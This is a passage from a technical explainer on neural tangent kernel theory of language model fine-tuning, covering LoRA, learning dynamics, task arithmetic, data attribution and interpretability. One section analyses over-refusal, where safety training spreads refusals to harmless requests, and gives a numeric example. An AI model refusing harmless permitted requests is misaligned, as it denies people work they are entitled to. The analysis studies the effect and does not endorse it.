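| New readout, no prompt | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Removing "It was" from the prompt hardly affects fine-tuning but lowers the kernel's accuracy by ten points. This is good evidence that the prompt influences the regime as well as the accuracy, since fine-tuning must have made up for the poor prompt in a way that the fixed kernel could not.

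The pretrained model's initial performance is a less reliable guide to whether the kernel will match fine-tuning. The kernel does worse than fine-tuning on MNLI and SNLI, three-class tasks where the pretrained model starts well above chance, but about as well on some two-class tasks where the model starts near chance. Malladi and colleagues call the behaviour on these sentence-comparison tasks a "deeper mystery".

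Fine-tuning's lead over the kernel also grew with more data on several tasks. Between 16 and 512 examples per class, it rose from 6.2 to 11.0 points on MNLI and from 0.5 to 8.5 points on paraphrase detection. It stayed near one point on SST-2 and shrank from 24.3 to 9.0 points on TREC. We therefore can't tell from the small datasets what happens when people fine-tune on many thousands of examples.

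### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) saves memory by training a small correction to each weight matrix instead of the matrix itself. It replaces W by W + BA, where B has k columns and A has k rows, and keeps W fixed. B starts random and A starts at zero, so the model's output is unchanged at first.

The gradient with respect to A is BᵀG, where G is the gradient of the output with respect to W. This is a random projection of G onto k dimensions. The tangent kernel consists of inner products of gradients, which random projections approximately preserve. Malladi and colleagues used this to prove that, for large enough k, LoRA has almost the same kernel as full fine-tuning with gradient descent. If full fine-tuning is kernel-like, LoRA therefore learns nearly the same function.

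A common choice is k = 8. For the gradient from a single token in one matrix, the projected squared length then has a typical error of √(2/k), or 50%. Each matrix has its own random B, so the errors partly cancel when the kernel adds up the contributions from all the matrices. With 24 matrices that contribute equally, the error would be about 10%.

In the experiments, LoRA and full fine-tuning performed similarly on several tasks. The theorem covers gradient descent but not Adam, and it doesn't explain why LoRA succeeds when full fine-tuning departs from kernel behaviour.

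### A penalty on distance from the pretrained weights

One way to make fine-tuning more linear is to penalise it for moving far. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add (λ/2)‖θ − θ_pre‖² to the loss. For squared loss and gradient flow, they proved that the distance from the pretrained weights after training time t is at most

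C(1 − e^(−λt))/λ,

where C depends on the initial error and on how sensitive the output is to the weights. Without the penalty, the bound is Ct, which grows without limit. With it, the bound levels off at C/λ. They also bound the gap between the outputs of the real and linearised models, but that bound still grows with training time.

The penalty was tested by fine-tuning RoBERTa-base with LoRA and AdamW on SST-2 and on CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. The gap in the table is the distance between the outputs of the fine-tuned model and those of its linearised counterpart.

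| Penalty λ | Weight movement, SST-2 | Gap, SST-2 | Accuracy, SST-2 | Gap, CoLA | Accuracy, CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% | 1.47 | 79.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% | 1.28 | 80.2% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% | 1.27 | 80.2% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% | 1.12 | 79.6% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% | 1.06 | 74.6% |

A strong penalty brings the two models closer, but only modestly until the penalty is strong enough to reduce accuracy. At λ = 10, the gap is 18% smaller than without a penalty on SST-2 and 24% smaller on CoLA. On SST-2, a weak penalty widens the gap while reducing the weight movement, so the distance the weights move is a poor measure of linearity on its own. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues state that their analysis covers only fine-tuning with the penalty, so the paper's title is too broad when applied to ordinary fine-tuning.

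They also used the kernel's condition number to predict performance before training. This is the ratio of the kernel's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, after adding a small constant to both. A high value means some components of the target are much slower to learn than others. In one setup, the condition number was 9.6 for IMDb film reviews, 39 for Yelp reviews, 451 for SST-2 and 2,320 for CoLA, and the accuracies fell in the same order, from 89.5% to 73.3%.

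This correlation is based on four datasets that differ in many other ways. Within a dataset, the condition number was much less informative. When the researchers fine-tuned different layers on IMDb, the condition number rose from 179 to 5,899 while accuracy stayed at about 89.5%.

### Measurements on LLaMA-3-8B

RoBERTa-base is small by current standards. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (Kowsher and Chen, 2026) reports measurements on LLaMA-3-8B, which has eight billion parameters. The paper proposes saving memory by sending gradients through only some token positions. Kowsher and Chen fine-tuned the model on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and measured how far each group of weights moved relative to its initial size. The average movement was at most 1.1% in every group, even with gradients through all positions. The attention weights that determine which tokens the model attends to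 moved least, by 0.2% to 0.5%.

Such a small movement doesn't by itself imply lazy training. A random matrix of width 4,096 with entries of size 1/64 has a Frobenius norm of 64 and roughly preserves the length of a typical input. If an update with 1% of that norm, or 0.64, is concentrated in a single direction, it changes the layer's output by 64% for an input along that direction.

Kowsher and Chen therefore also compared the inner products of hidden activations before and after fine-tuning, this time with gradients through only the last 100 positions. On BoolQ, the alignment between the two kernels was above 0.95 at every layer and position they tested, with a median of 0.98. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it was between 0.92 and 0.97, and almost all of the change happened in the first of four epochs.

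These numbers suggest that fine-tuning preserved most of the hidden geometry, but they are weaker evidence of kernel behaviour than they appear. The kernel compares activations instead of gradients, so it is the kernel for training a new readout, not the full tangent kernel. The alignment formula also doesn't subtract the component that all hidden states share. Suppose this component makes up 80% of the squared length of every hidden state, and the other 20% encodes one yes-or-no property before fine-tuning and an unrelated one afterwards. The alignment is still 0.94, even though everything that distinguishes the inputs has changed.

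Kowsher and Chen use the kernel theory to guide the design of their method, and don't claim that training is exactly lazy. In their experiments, full fine-tuning on ARC-Challenge raised accuracy on that test from 44% to 73%, but lowered it on four other benchmarks by an average of 6.6 points.

### How training on one answer changes other answers

The tangent kernel can describe such side effects one step at a time. Ren and Sutherland (2025) developed this approach for language models. As *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets it out, a training step on prompt x with answer y changes the log-probabilities of the possible next tokens after another prompt x′ by approximately

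Δ log π(x′) = −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y).

G is the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits on x. For cross-entropy, it is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the correct token's entry. K is the empirical NTK at the current weights. Given G, it determines how a training step on x changes the logits on x′. A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities, taking into account that the probabilities must sum to 1.

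*Discern Truth from Falsehood* applies the formula to over-refusal, in which a model trained to refuse harmful requests also refuses harmless ones. Suppose a model can only refuse or comply, and it refuses a harmful request 20% of the time and a similarly worded harmless request 5% of the time. For simplicity, let K multiply every logit by the same number, which is 1 for the harmful request with itself, 0.5 for the similar request and 0 for an unrelated one.

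One large step with η = 1 trains the model to refuse the harmful request. G is −0.8 for refusing and 0.8 for complying, so the refusal logit rises relative to the compliance logit, by 1.6 on the harmful request and by 0.8 on the similar harmless one. The probability of refusal rises from 20% to 55% on the harmful request and from 5% to 10% on the harmless one, and stays the same on the unrelated request. A model whose kernel separated the two similar requests better would avoid much of the increase on the harmless one.

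The formula also explains a problem with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a squeezing effect, in which making the rejected answer less likely can also make the preferred answer less likely as training goes on.

A prompt with four possible one-token answers illustrates how this happens. Lowering the rejected answer's probability raises each other answer's logit in proportion to that answer's current probability, so the most likely of them gains most. The table shows the result of one step with ηK = 1, first with this update alone and then with an update one fifth as strong that also raises the preferred answer's probability.

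| Answer | Start | Push down only | Both pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 70% | 79.4% | 77.3% |
| Second most likely | 25% | 18.1% | 19.3% |
| Preferred in the training data | 4% | 2.3% | 3.2% |
| Rejected | 1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The preferred answer loses probability in both cases, and most of the gain goes to an answer outside the training pair. If both pushes were equally strong on the same prompt, the preferred answer would gain probability. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes the squeezing effect to "easy negatives", rejected answers whose loss is already small but which are still pushed down disproportionately hard.

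The success of this analysis is not evidence that fine-tuning is lazy, because the formula uses the kernel at the current weights and so holds for a small step in any smooth network. Predicting many steps ahead requires the kernel to be somewhat stable, but not fixed. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports that Ren and Sutherland tested a weaker assumption of this kind and found that the relative influence of one input on others stayed roughly stable during fine-tuning. This assumption can hold even if the kernel grows or shrinks a lot.

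### Adding and subtracting fine-tuned skills

Task arithmetic is another test of linearity. Separate copies of a pretrained model are fine-tuned on different tasks, and subtracting the pretrained weights from each copy's weights gives a task vector, τ = θ_tuned − θ_pre. Adding several task vectors to the pretrained weights can give one model several skills, and subtracting a vector can remove a skill.

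In a linearised model, the effects of two task vectors add up exactly:

f_lin(x; θ_pre + τ₁ + τ₂) = f(x; θ_pre) + ∇f(x; θ_pre)·τ₁ + ∇f(x; θ_pre)·τ₂.

In a real model, the effects of two task vectors can multiply as well as add. In the model f = wu with both weights at 1, suppose one task vector raises w by 0.5 and the other raises u by 0.5. With both vectors applied, the linearised model outputs 2, but the actual model outputs 2.25.

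For task arithmetic to work, τ₂ must also leave the first task's outputs unchanged, which exact addition doesn't guarantee. Researchers call this property weight disentanglement. If gradient descent trains the linearised model, τ₂ is a weighted sum of gradients on the second task's examples. Its effect on an input x from the first task is then a weighted sum of the kernel values between x and those examples. The tasks don't interfere if these kernel values are close to zero.

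In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023), Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard found that linearised models were more disentangled than ordinary ones. But when they put the weights from ordinary fine-tuning into the linearised model, it did worse on the individual tasks than the original fine-tuned model, so the fine-tuning had left the kernel regime. Training the linearised model directly reduced this gap without losing disentanglement, and the resulting task vectors were better for adding and subtracting skills than those from ordinary fine-tuning.

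Their models were versions of CLIP, which matches images with text, so the result doesn't carry over directly to language models. Linearised training also doesn't guarantee that tasks stay separate. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) adds a penalty to linearised training to encourage this separation.

### Long post-training and reinforcement learning

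The argument for kernel behaviour is weaker for the much longer post-training that developers usually use to turn a pretrained language model into an assistant. This post-training often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and receives rewards for good ones. Malladi and colleagues' theorem requires a model that is nearly right at the start, which is unlikely if the purpose of training is to teach it to solve problems it usually fails. Their kernel for Adam also applies only early in training.

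Small changes can add up over a long run. Suppose a short run moves the weights by 1%. A run with 100 times as many similar steps would move them by about 10% if successive 1% movements were in unrelated directions, and by up to 100% if they were all in the same direction. In reinforcement learning, the training data also change, because the model's answers change as it learns. The initial data would then not be enough to predict the outcome, even if the kernel stayed fixed.

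*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) uses the empirical NTK to analyse reinforcement learning, both theoretically and experimentally, but using this kernel does not imply that training is lazy. The measurements on RoBERTa-base and LLaMA-3-8B come from much shorter supervised runs, so extending their conclusions to long reinforcement learning runs would be speculative. A direct test would compare the empirical NTK at successive checkpoints of a long reinforcement learning run with the NTK at its start, after removing differences in overall scale and the component common to all inputs.

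## What each regime implies for explaining a trained model

A study of single neurons in a lazy network would mostly find random features, because what the network has learned lies in how it weighs its training examples. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the structure that feature learning builds into the hidden layers, namely the features a trained network represents and the circuits that compute with them.

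### Tracing a kernel's output to its training data

A kernel predictor's output at input x is a sum over the training examples, with example i contributing αᵢK(x, xᵢ). The data and the kernel also determine the weights αᵢ, so they explain the output completely, except for a random term that a single network retains from its initial function.

There is still more than one way to divide the output among the examples. In the earlier case of two training inputs 30° apart, with correct outputs of 1 and 0, the predictor outputs 0.68 on a new input between them. The table shows each example's term in the sum and how much the output would change without that example.

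| Training example | Correct output | Term in the sum | Output with it minus output without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2.68 | 0.68 |
| Second | 0 | −1.99 | −0.27 |

The terms are large because the two inputs are similar and their votes mostly cancel. Removing one example also changes the other's vote weight. The effect of including an example is its vote weight times the part of its similarity to x that the other examples can't account for, which is −2.24 × 0.12 for the second example. Data attribution, which traces a model's outputs to its training data, usually tries to estimate this effect.

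### Data attribution for trained networks

With a neural network, one could measure the effect directly by retraining without each example in turn, but this is far too expensive. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, instead treat the finished network as a kernel machine:

1. Linearise the network around its final weights. Its features are then the gradients at those weights, and its kernel is the empirical NTK of the trained network.
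2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix to make it much shorter while roughly preserving inner products.
3. Apply a standard formula for the effect of removing one example from a logistic regression.
4. Average the results over several networks trained on random subsets of the data, and set small scores to zero.

For a single network, the score of training example i for a test example z is

τᵢ(z) = φ(z)·(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ × (1 − pᵢ).

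Here φ(z) and φᵢ are the shortened gradients, Φ contains those of all training examples, and pᵢ is the probability the network gives to example i's correct label. An example with pᵢ = 0.99 therefore has one-fiftieth the weight of an otherwise identical one with pᵢ = 0.5. The inverse matrix reduces the influence of gradient directions that many examples share.

To test the scores, Park and colleagues drew 100 random halves of a training set and trained five networks on each half. They then checked whether the summed scores of the examples in each half correctly ranked the networks' outputs. On image classifiers and a fine-tuned BERT model, TRAK did about as well as a method that requires thousands of retrained networks, and it used on average over 100 times less computation. In one test item, the BERT model had to judge whether a passage answered a question about the genre of the band Lindisfarne.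 By TRAK's scores, the most helpful training example was about the genre of music at a nightclub, and the most harmful was about Madonna's early genre.

TRAK linearises networks after they have learned their features, so its success is not evidence that they trained lazily. It assumes only that training without some of the examples would have led to a nearby solution. A network retrained on different data could learn different features, and scores from a single network can't reflect this.

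Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* that linearisation can introduce errors as large as the influence being estimated. The random projection also causes substantial errors if it compresses the gradients a lot. TRAK therefore doesn't preserve the exact ranking of training examples, but it does separate highly influential examples from weakly influential ones. Their main theorems cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, whereas wide networks usually have more parameters than examples.

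Data attribution can account for features that change during training. *MAGIC* (2025) differentiates through the entire training run to calculate how the output would respond to a small change in each example's weight in the loss, including through the example's effect on the features. The method still assumes that the effects of removing several examples add up, which makes it linear in the data, but it does not assume the network is linear in its weights. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), MAGIC's predictions are nearly perfect, and each calculation takes about as much compute as training the model.

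Less compute-intensive methods that follow the training path with first-order approximations are less reliable over long runs. In experiments on language models with up to about a billion parameters, *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) identifies the learning rate and the length of the path as the two factors that govern the error from this approximation. One would expect this if the approximation gets worse as the weights move further.

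### Guarantees that hold only in the kernel regime

A wide network usually has infinitely many weight settings that fit its training data perfectly. According to theory, gradient flow in the kernel regime converges to the one closest to the initial weights θ₀. Adding a penalty λ‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss and letting λ shrink to zero leads to the same setting. This makes the trained network equivalent to a Gaussian process fitted to the data, which gives a principled way to handle noisy labels and estimate uncertainty.

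Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* that this equivalence fails when a network learns features. In a lazy network, the gradients stay fixed, so the weights move within a flat surface that also contains the straight line back to their initial values. In a feature-learning network, the gradients change direction during training and the surface curves. The penalty then pulls the weights partly in directions that leave the training outputs unchanged but can change the outputs on other inputs.

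Their example uses two-weight models that have to output 1. The table shows the solutions when the weights start at (2, 0), in the limit where the strength of both penalties goes to zero.

| Output | Gradient flow | Penalty on distance from the start | Penalty on weight size |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ + θ₂ | (1.50, −0.50) | (1.50, −0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| θ₁θ₂ | (2.06, 0.49) | (2.11, 0.47) | (1, 1) |

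According to the theorem, only the linear model ends at the same point with and without the distance penalty. The theorem is stated without exceptions, but it is better read as a claim about typical starting points, because the product model also reaches (1, 1) in both cases when it starts from (0.5, 0.5).

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues used the same distance penalty to make fine-tuning more linear. Whittle and colleagues' result means that even a very weak penalty of this kind can change which solution a feature-learning network reaches. They propose measuring distance along the curved surface instead. Since this is impractical for large networks, they approximate it with the squared length of the training path. They show that this approximation is closely related to early stopping.

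They tested the approximation by fine-tuning pretrained networks to predict ages from photographs and ratings from reviews. When the penalty weight λ was high, the two usual penalties increased the test error sharply, while the path-length penalty increased it only mildly. With weak penalties and early stopping, all three performed about the same. The same λ doesn't make different penalties equally strong, so the comparison at high λ is less informative than it looks.

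Whittle and colleagues also derive a replacement for the Gaussian process, but it is not yet known whether the replacement stays consistent when the training set changes. This matters for data attribution, which tries to predict what would happen if the training set were different.

### The Fourier solution to modular addition

Suppose a network has to add two numbers modulo a prime, such as 29. If the network were a kernel machine, we could explain its output by listing similar training sums and how much each one counts towards the answer. Networks that learn features on this task often arrive at an algorithm that people can write down, which explains the answer in terms of the network's internal structure.

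The algorithm places the 29 numbers around a circle, so that adding becomes rotation. For a frequency ω = 2πk/29, the network represents each number by a cosine and a sine, and combines them using

cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb).

A network that uses squaring as its nonlinear function can produce the products, because (u + v)² − (u − v)² = 4uv. It then scores each possible answer c by adding up cos(ω(a + b − c)) over its frequencies ω. With all 14 frequencies, the correct answer scores 14 and every other answer scores −0.5. This explanation also covers sums outside the training set and can be checked against the weights.

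### Finding features in the kernel of a trained network

The empirical NTK of a trained network can also be searched for such features. Each eigenvector of the kernel assigns a number to every input, so it can be compared with a known pattern such as cos(ωa). For a trained network with one hidden layer and a squaring activation, two of the overlap scores between the leading eigenvectors and groups of Fourier patterns are 27.54 and 26.53, out of a maximum of 28 (one for each sine and cosine at the 14 frequencies). The eigenvectors therefore contain nearly all of these patterns.

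Some of this overlap exists before training. The network receives a and b as one-hot vectors, so the inner product of two inputs is the number of addends they share in the same position. In a very wide random network, the kernel for one output is a constant plus a multiple of the square of this number. The square is 4 for identical inputs, 1 for inputs that share one addend and 0 otherwise. For the squared part, patterns that depend on a alone or b alone have an eigenvalue of 29 + 2 = 31, compared with 2 for patterns that depend on both and average to zero over each. There are 56 independent patterns of the first kind, not counting the constant pattern, and all of them come from the architecture and the format of the data.

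Patterns that depend on the sum a + b are better evidence of learning. The overlap with the relevant Fourier patterns changes during training, fastest around the onset of grokking.

A high score shows that the kernel groups inputs by an addend or by the sum, but not which functions of that number the network computes. The 28 waves together can express any zero-average function of a number modulo 29, so even a perfect score of 28 doesn't show that the network uses sines and cosines.

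A one-layer transformer gives a more specific test, because it uses only a few frequencies, which differ between runs. In a run with two frequencies, the top five eigenvectors of the kernel for the output weights scored 3.97 out of 4 for patterns of the sum at those frequencies, compared with 0.14 for a control. The agreement was weaker, at 4.36 out of 8, in a run with four frequencies and a test accuracy of only 67%. However, the kernel for the output weights is just the inner product of the final hidden activations, so one could have found the same patterns from those activations without computing gradients.

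### Grammatical features in a small language model

Gradients could be more useful in Gemma-3-270M, Google's 270-million-parameter language model. A test on this model used 1,024 short passages from simple children's stories and labelled the next word by its grammar, for example as a noun or a past-tense verb. At each of the model's 18 layers, the test compared the top 25 eigenvectors of a kernel for one weight matrix with the top 25 principal components of the activations. For each label, half of the passages were used to choose the best direction from each method, and the other half to test it.

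Each score in the table is the probability that a random passage with the label ranks above a random passage without it. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Next word | Best kernel eigenvector | Best principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Adverb | 0.838 | 0.789 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Past tense | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Infinitive | 0.9995 | 0.983 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

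The kernel did better on 13 of the 14 labels. Three further samples of passages gave similar results, and in total the kernel did better in 49 of 55 comparisons. Some eigenvectors are also easy to interpret. For example, the passages that scored highest on one ended in phrases such as "started to" and "couldn't", which usually come before an infinitive.

This evidence is promising but early. Most of the differences are small, and principal components are a fairly weak baseline. The labels describe the next word, which probably favours a kernel made from gradients of the model's predictions. Nobody has yet changed the model along one of these eigenvectors to see whether its output changes as expected, so the results don't show that the model uses them.

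None of these trained models is in the kernel regime, and the method doesn't require them to be. Their kernels contain features that training created, and the eigenvectors describe those features. But one can't use the eigenvectors to calculate the model's outputs from its training data, as one could with a lazy network. No theory yet explains why the eigenvectors should match the features a network uses.

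### In-context learning without feature learning

A language model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Many researchers attribute this ability, called in-context learning, to circuits that form during training. Turnbull and Simon (2026) showed in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* that a fixed kernel can also do a simple version of it.

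They used a setup that Allan Raventós and colleagues introduced in 2023, in which each task is a hidden vector β with d entries. The model receives L example inputs with their labels yᵢ = β·xᵢ plus noise, followed by a new input x_(L+1), and has to predict β·x_(L+1). It trains on many such prompts drawn from a fixed set of T tasks and is then tested on tasks outside that set. A kernel method treats the whole prompt as a single input, a long list of numbers.

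A model does best on the training prompts by memorising the T training tasks. It compares the examples in the prompt with those tasks and answers with an average of the tasks that fit. On new tasks, a model does better if it ignores the training tasks and estimates β from the examples in the prompt. It is therefore puzzling that training ever produces a model that generalises.

Turnbull and Simon calculated the kernel's eigenvalues for this problem. The kernel learns simple polynomials of the prompt before complicated ones, which leads to three phases as the number of training prompts grows:

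1. The kernel learns the average of the training tasks and applies it to every prompt.
2. It learns a polynomial of degree three, (y₁x₁ + … + y_Lx_L)·x_(L+1), and can solve new tasks approximately.
3. It learns polynomials of higher degree, which pull its answers towards the training tasks, so it gets worse on new ones.

A small example shows why the second phase works. Suppose β = (2, −1), and the prompt contains the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) with labels 2 and −1. Multiplying each input by its label and adding the results gives β. With random inputs, the sum is only approximately proportional to β. With L examples in d dimensions, the degree-three term captures a fraction L/(L + d + 1) of the ideal solution on average. This is 64% for 16 examples in 8 dimensions and 96% for 96 examples in 3 dimensions.

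In this account, the kernel generalises because it is still learning to memorise. This also explains why in-context learning can appear during training and later fade, which others had attributed to competition between circuits.

Exact kernel regression could handle only tens of thousands of prompts, too few to reach the third phase. Turnbull and Simon therefore trained networks with a frozen random first layer, which have fixed features but can process billions of prompts. With eight training tasks, the error on new tasks fell between about 100,000 and a million prompts and began to rise after about 10 million. In another run, they chose four tasks in three dimensions that averaged zero and varied equally in every direction. The network generalised almost perfectly and had not begun to memorise after about a billion prompts.

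Turnbull and Simon gave the kernel some help in these experiments by choosing its fixed features with knowledge of the task. They made it linear in the new input and left out polynomials that the task doesn't need. They expect ordinary kernels to behave the same way with enough data, and their calculated eigenvalues agreed well with those of several standard kernels, including the NTK of a ReLU network.

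### Transformers on the same task

Turnbull and Simon also trained 12-layer transformers with Adam, and these models can learn features. Each was trained on a set of 256 tasks. The sets had the same average and the same spread in every direction but differed in kurtosis, a fourth-order statistic that measures how far a distribution's tails depart from those of a Gaussian. In the theory, a model needs such higher-order statistics to memorise.

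All the transformers approached the generalising solution at first. The one with ordinary random tasks then started to memorise, one with reduced kurtosis started later, and one with almost no kurtosis kept generalising for all 300,000 steps. So the number of tasks can't be the only thing that determines when a transformer memorises.

Comparing the tasks with reduced kurtosis to those with almost none best isolates the effect of kurtosis, because both sets were symmetric. The ordinary set was also skewed, which could have contributed to its earlier memorisation.

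The results mean that successful in-context learning is not by itself evidence of feature learning or of a particular circuit. But they don't show that language models learn in context with fixed features. The transformers' behaviour matched the order that the kernel theory predicts, but two models can learn the same statistics in the same order through different internal mechanisms. Turnbull and Simon also note that feature learning makes in-context learning more efficient, and that they studied only linear tasks with Gaussian inputs. A language model prompted to translate a sentence or follow the style of a program may need quite different computations.

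### How a theory of training could support interpretability

Simon and colleagues compare the theory of training to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. The theory makes quantitative predictions but is too low-level to explain what a feature means. Interpretability deals with meaning but still relies largely on human judgement. They think each field could supply what the other lacks.

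Interpretability researchers often assume that features are directions in activation space, that only a few are active on any input, that circuits occupy identifiable parts of a network, and that complex computations are built from simpler ones. A theory of training could explain when and why these assumptions hold, and how circuits form. Interpretability research, in turn, gives theorists specific findings to explain, such as the Fourier features in networks trained on modular addition, which have already led to theoretical work.

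Simon and colleagues cite NTK-based attribution methods as an example of how a theory can be useful without describing the whole model. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) connects such methods to interpretability by tracing language models' circuits, instead of their outputs, back to training data. It then changes the data to test whether the circuits form differently. This kind of explanation requires feature learning, because training would not have formed the circuits in a lazy network.

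Simon and colleagues argue, on AI safety, that people can't easily regulate or control a technology they can't describe. They hope that theory will identify the variables that matter in large models and put interpretability on firmer foundations, but so far this is mostly a research programme. They also argue that even if AI systems soon understand themselves better than people do, human oversight will still require a theory that humans can follow, unless we trust the systems to police themselves.
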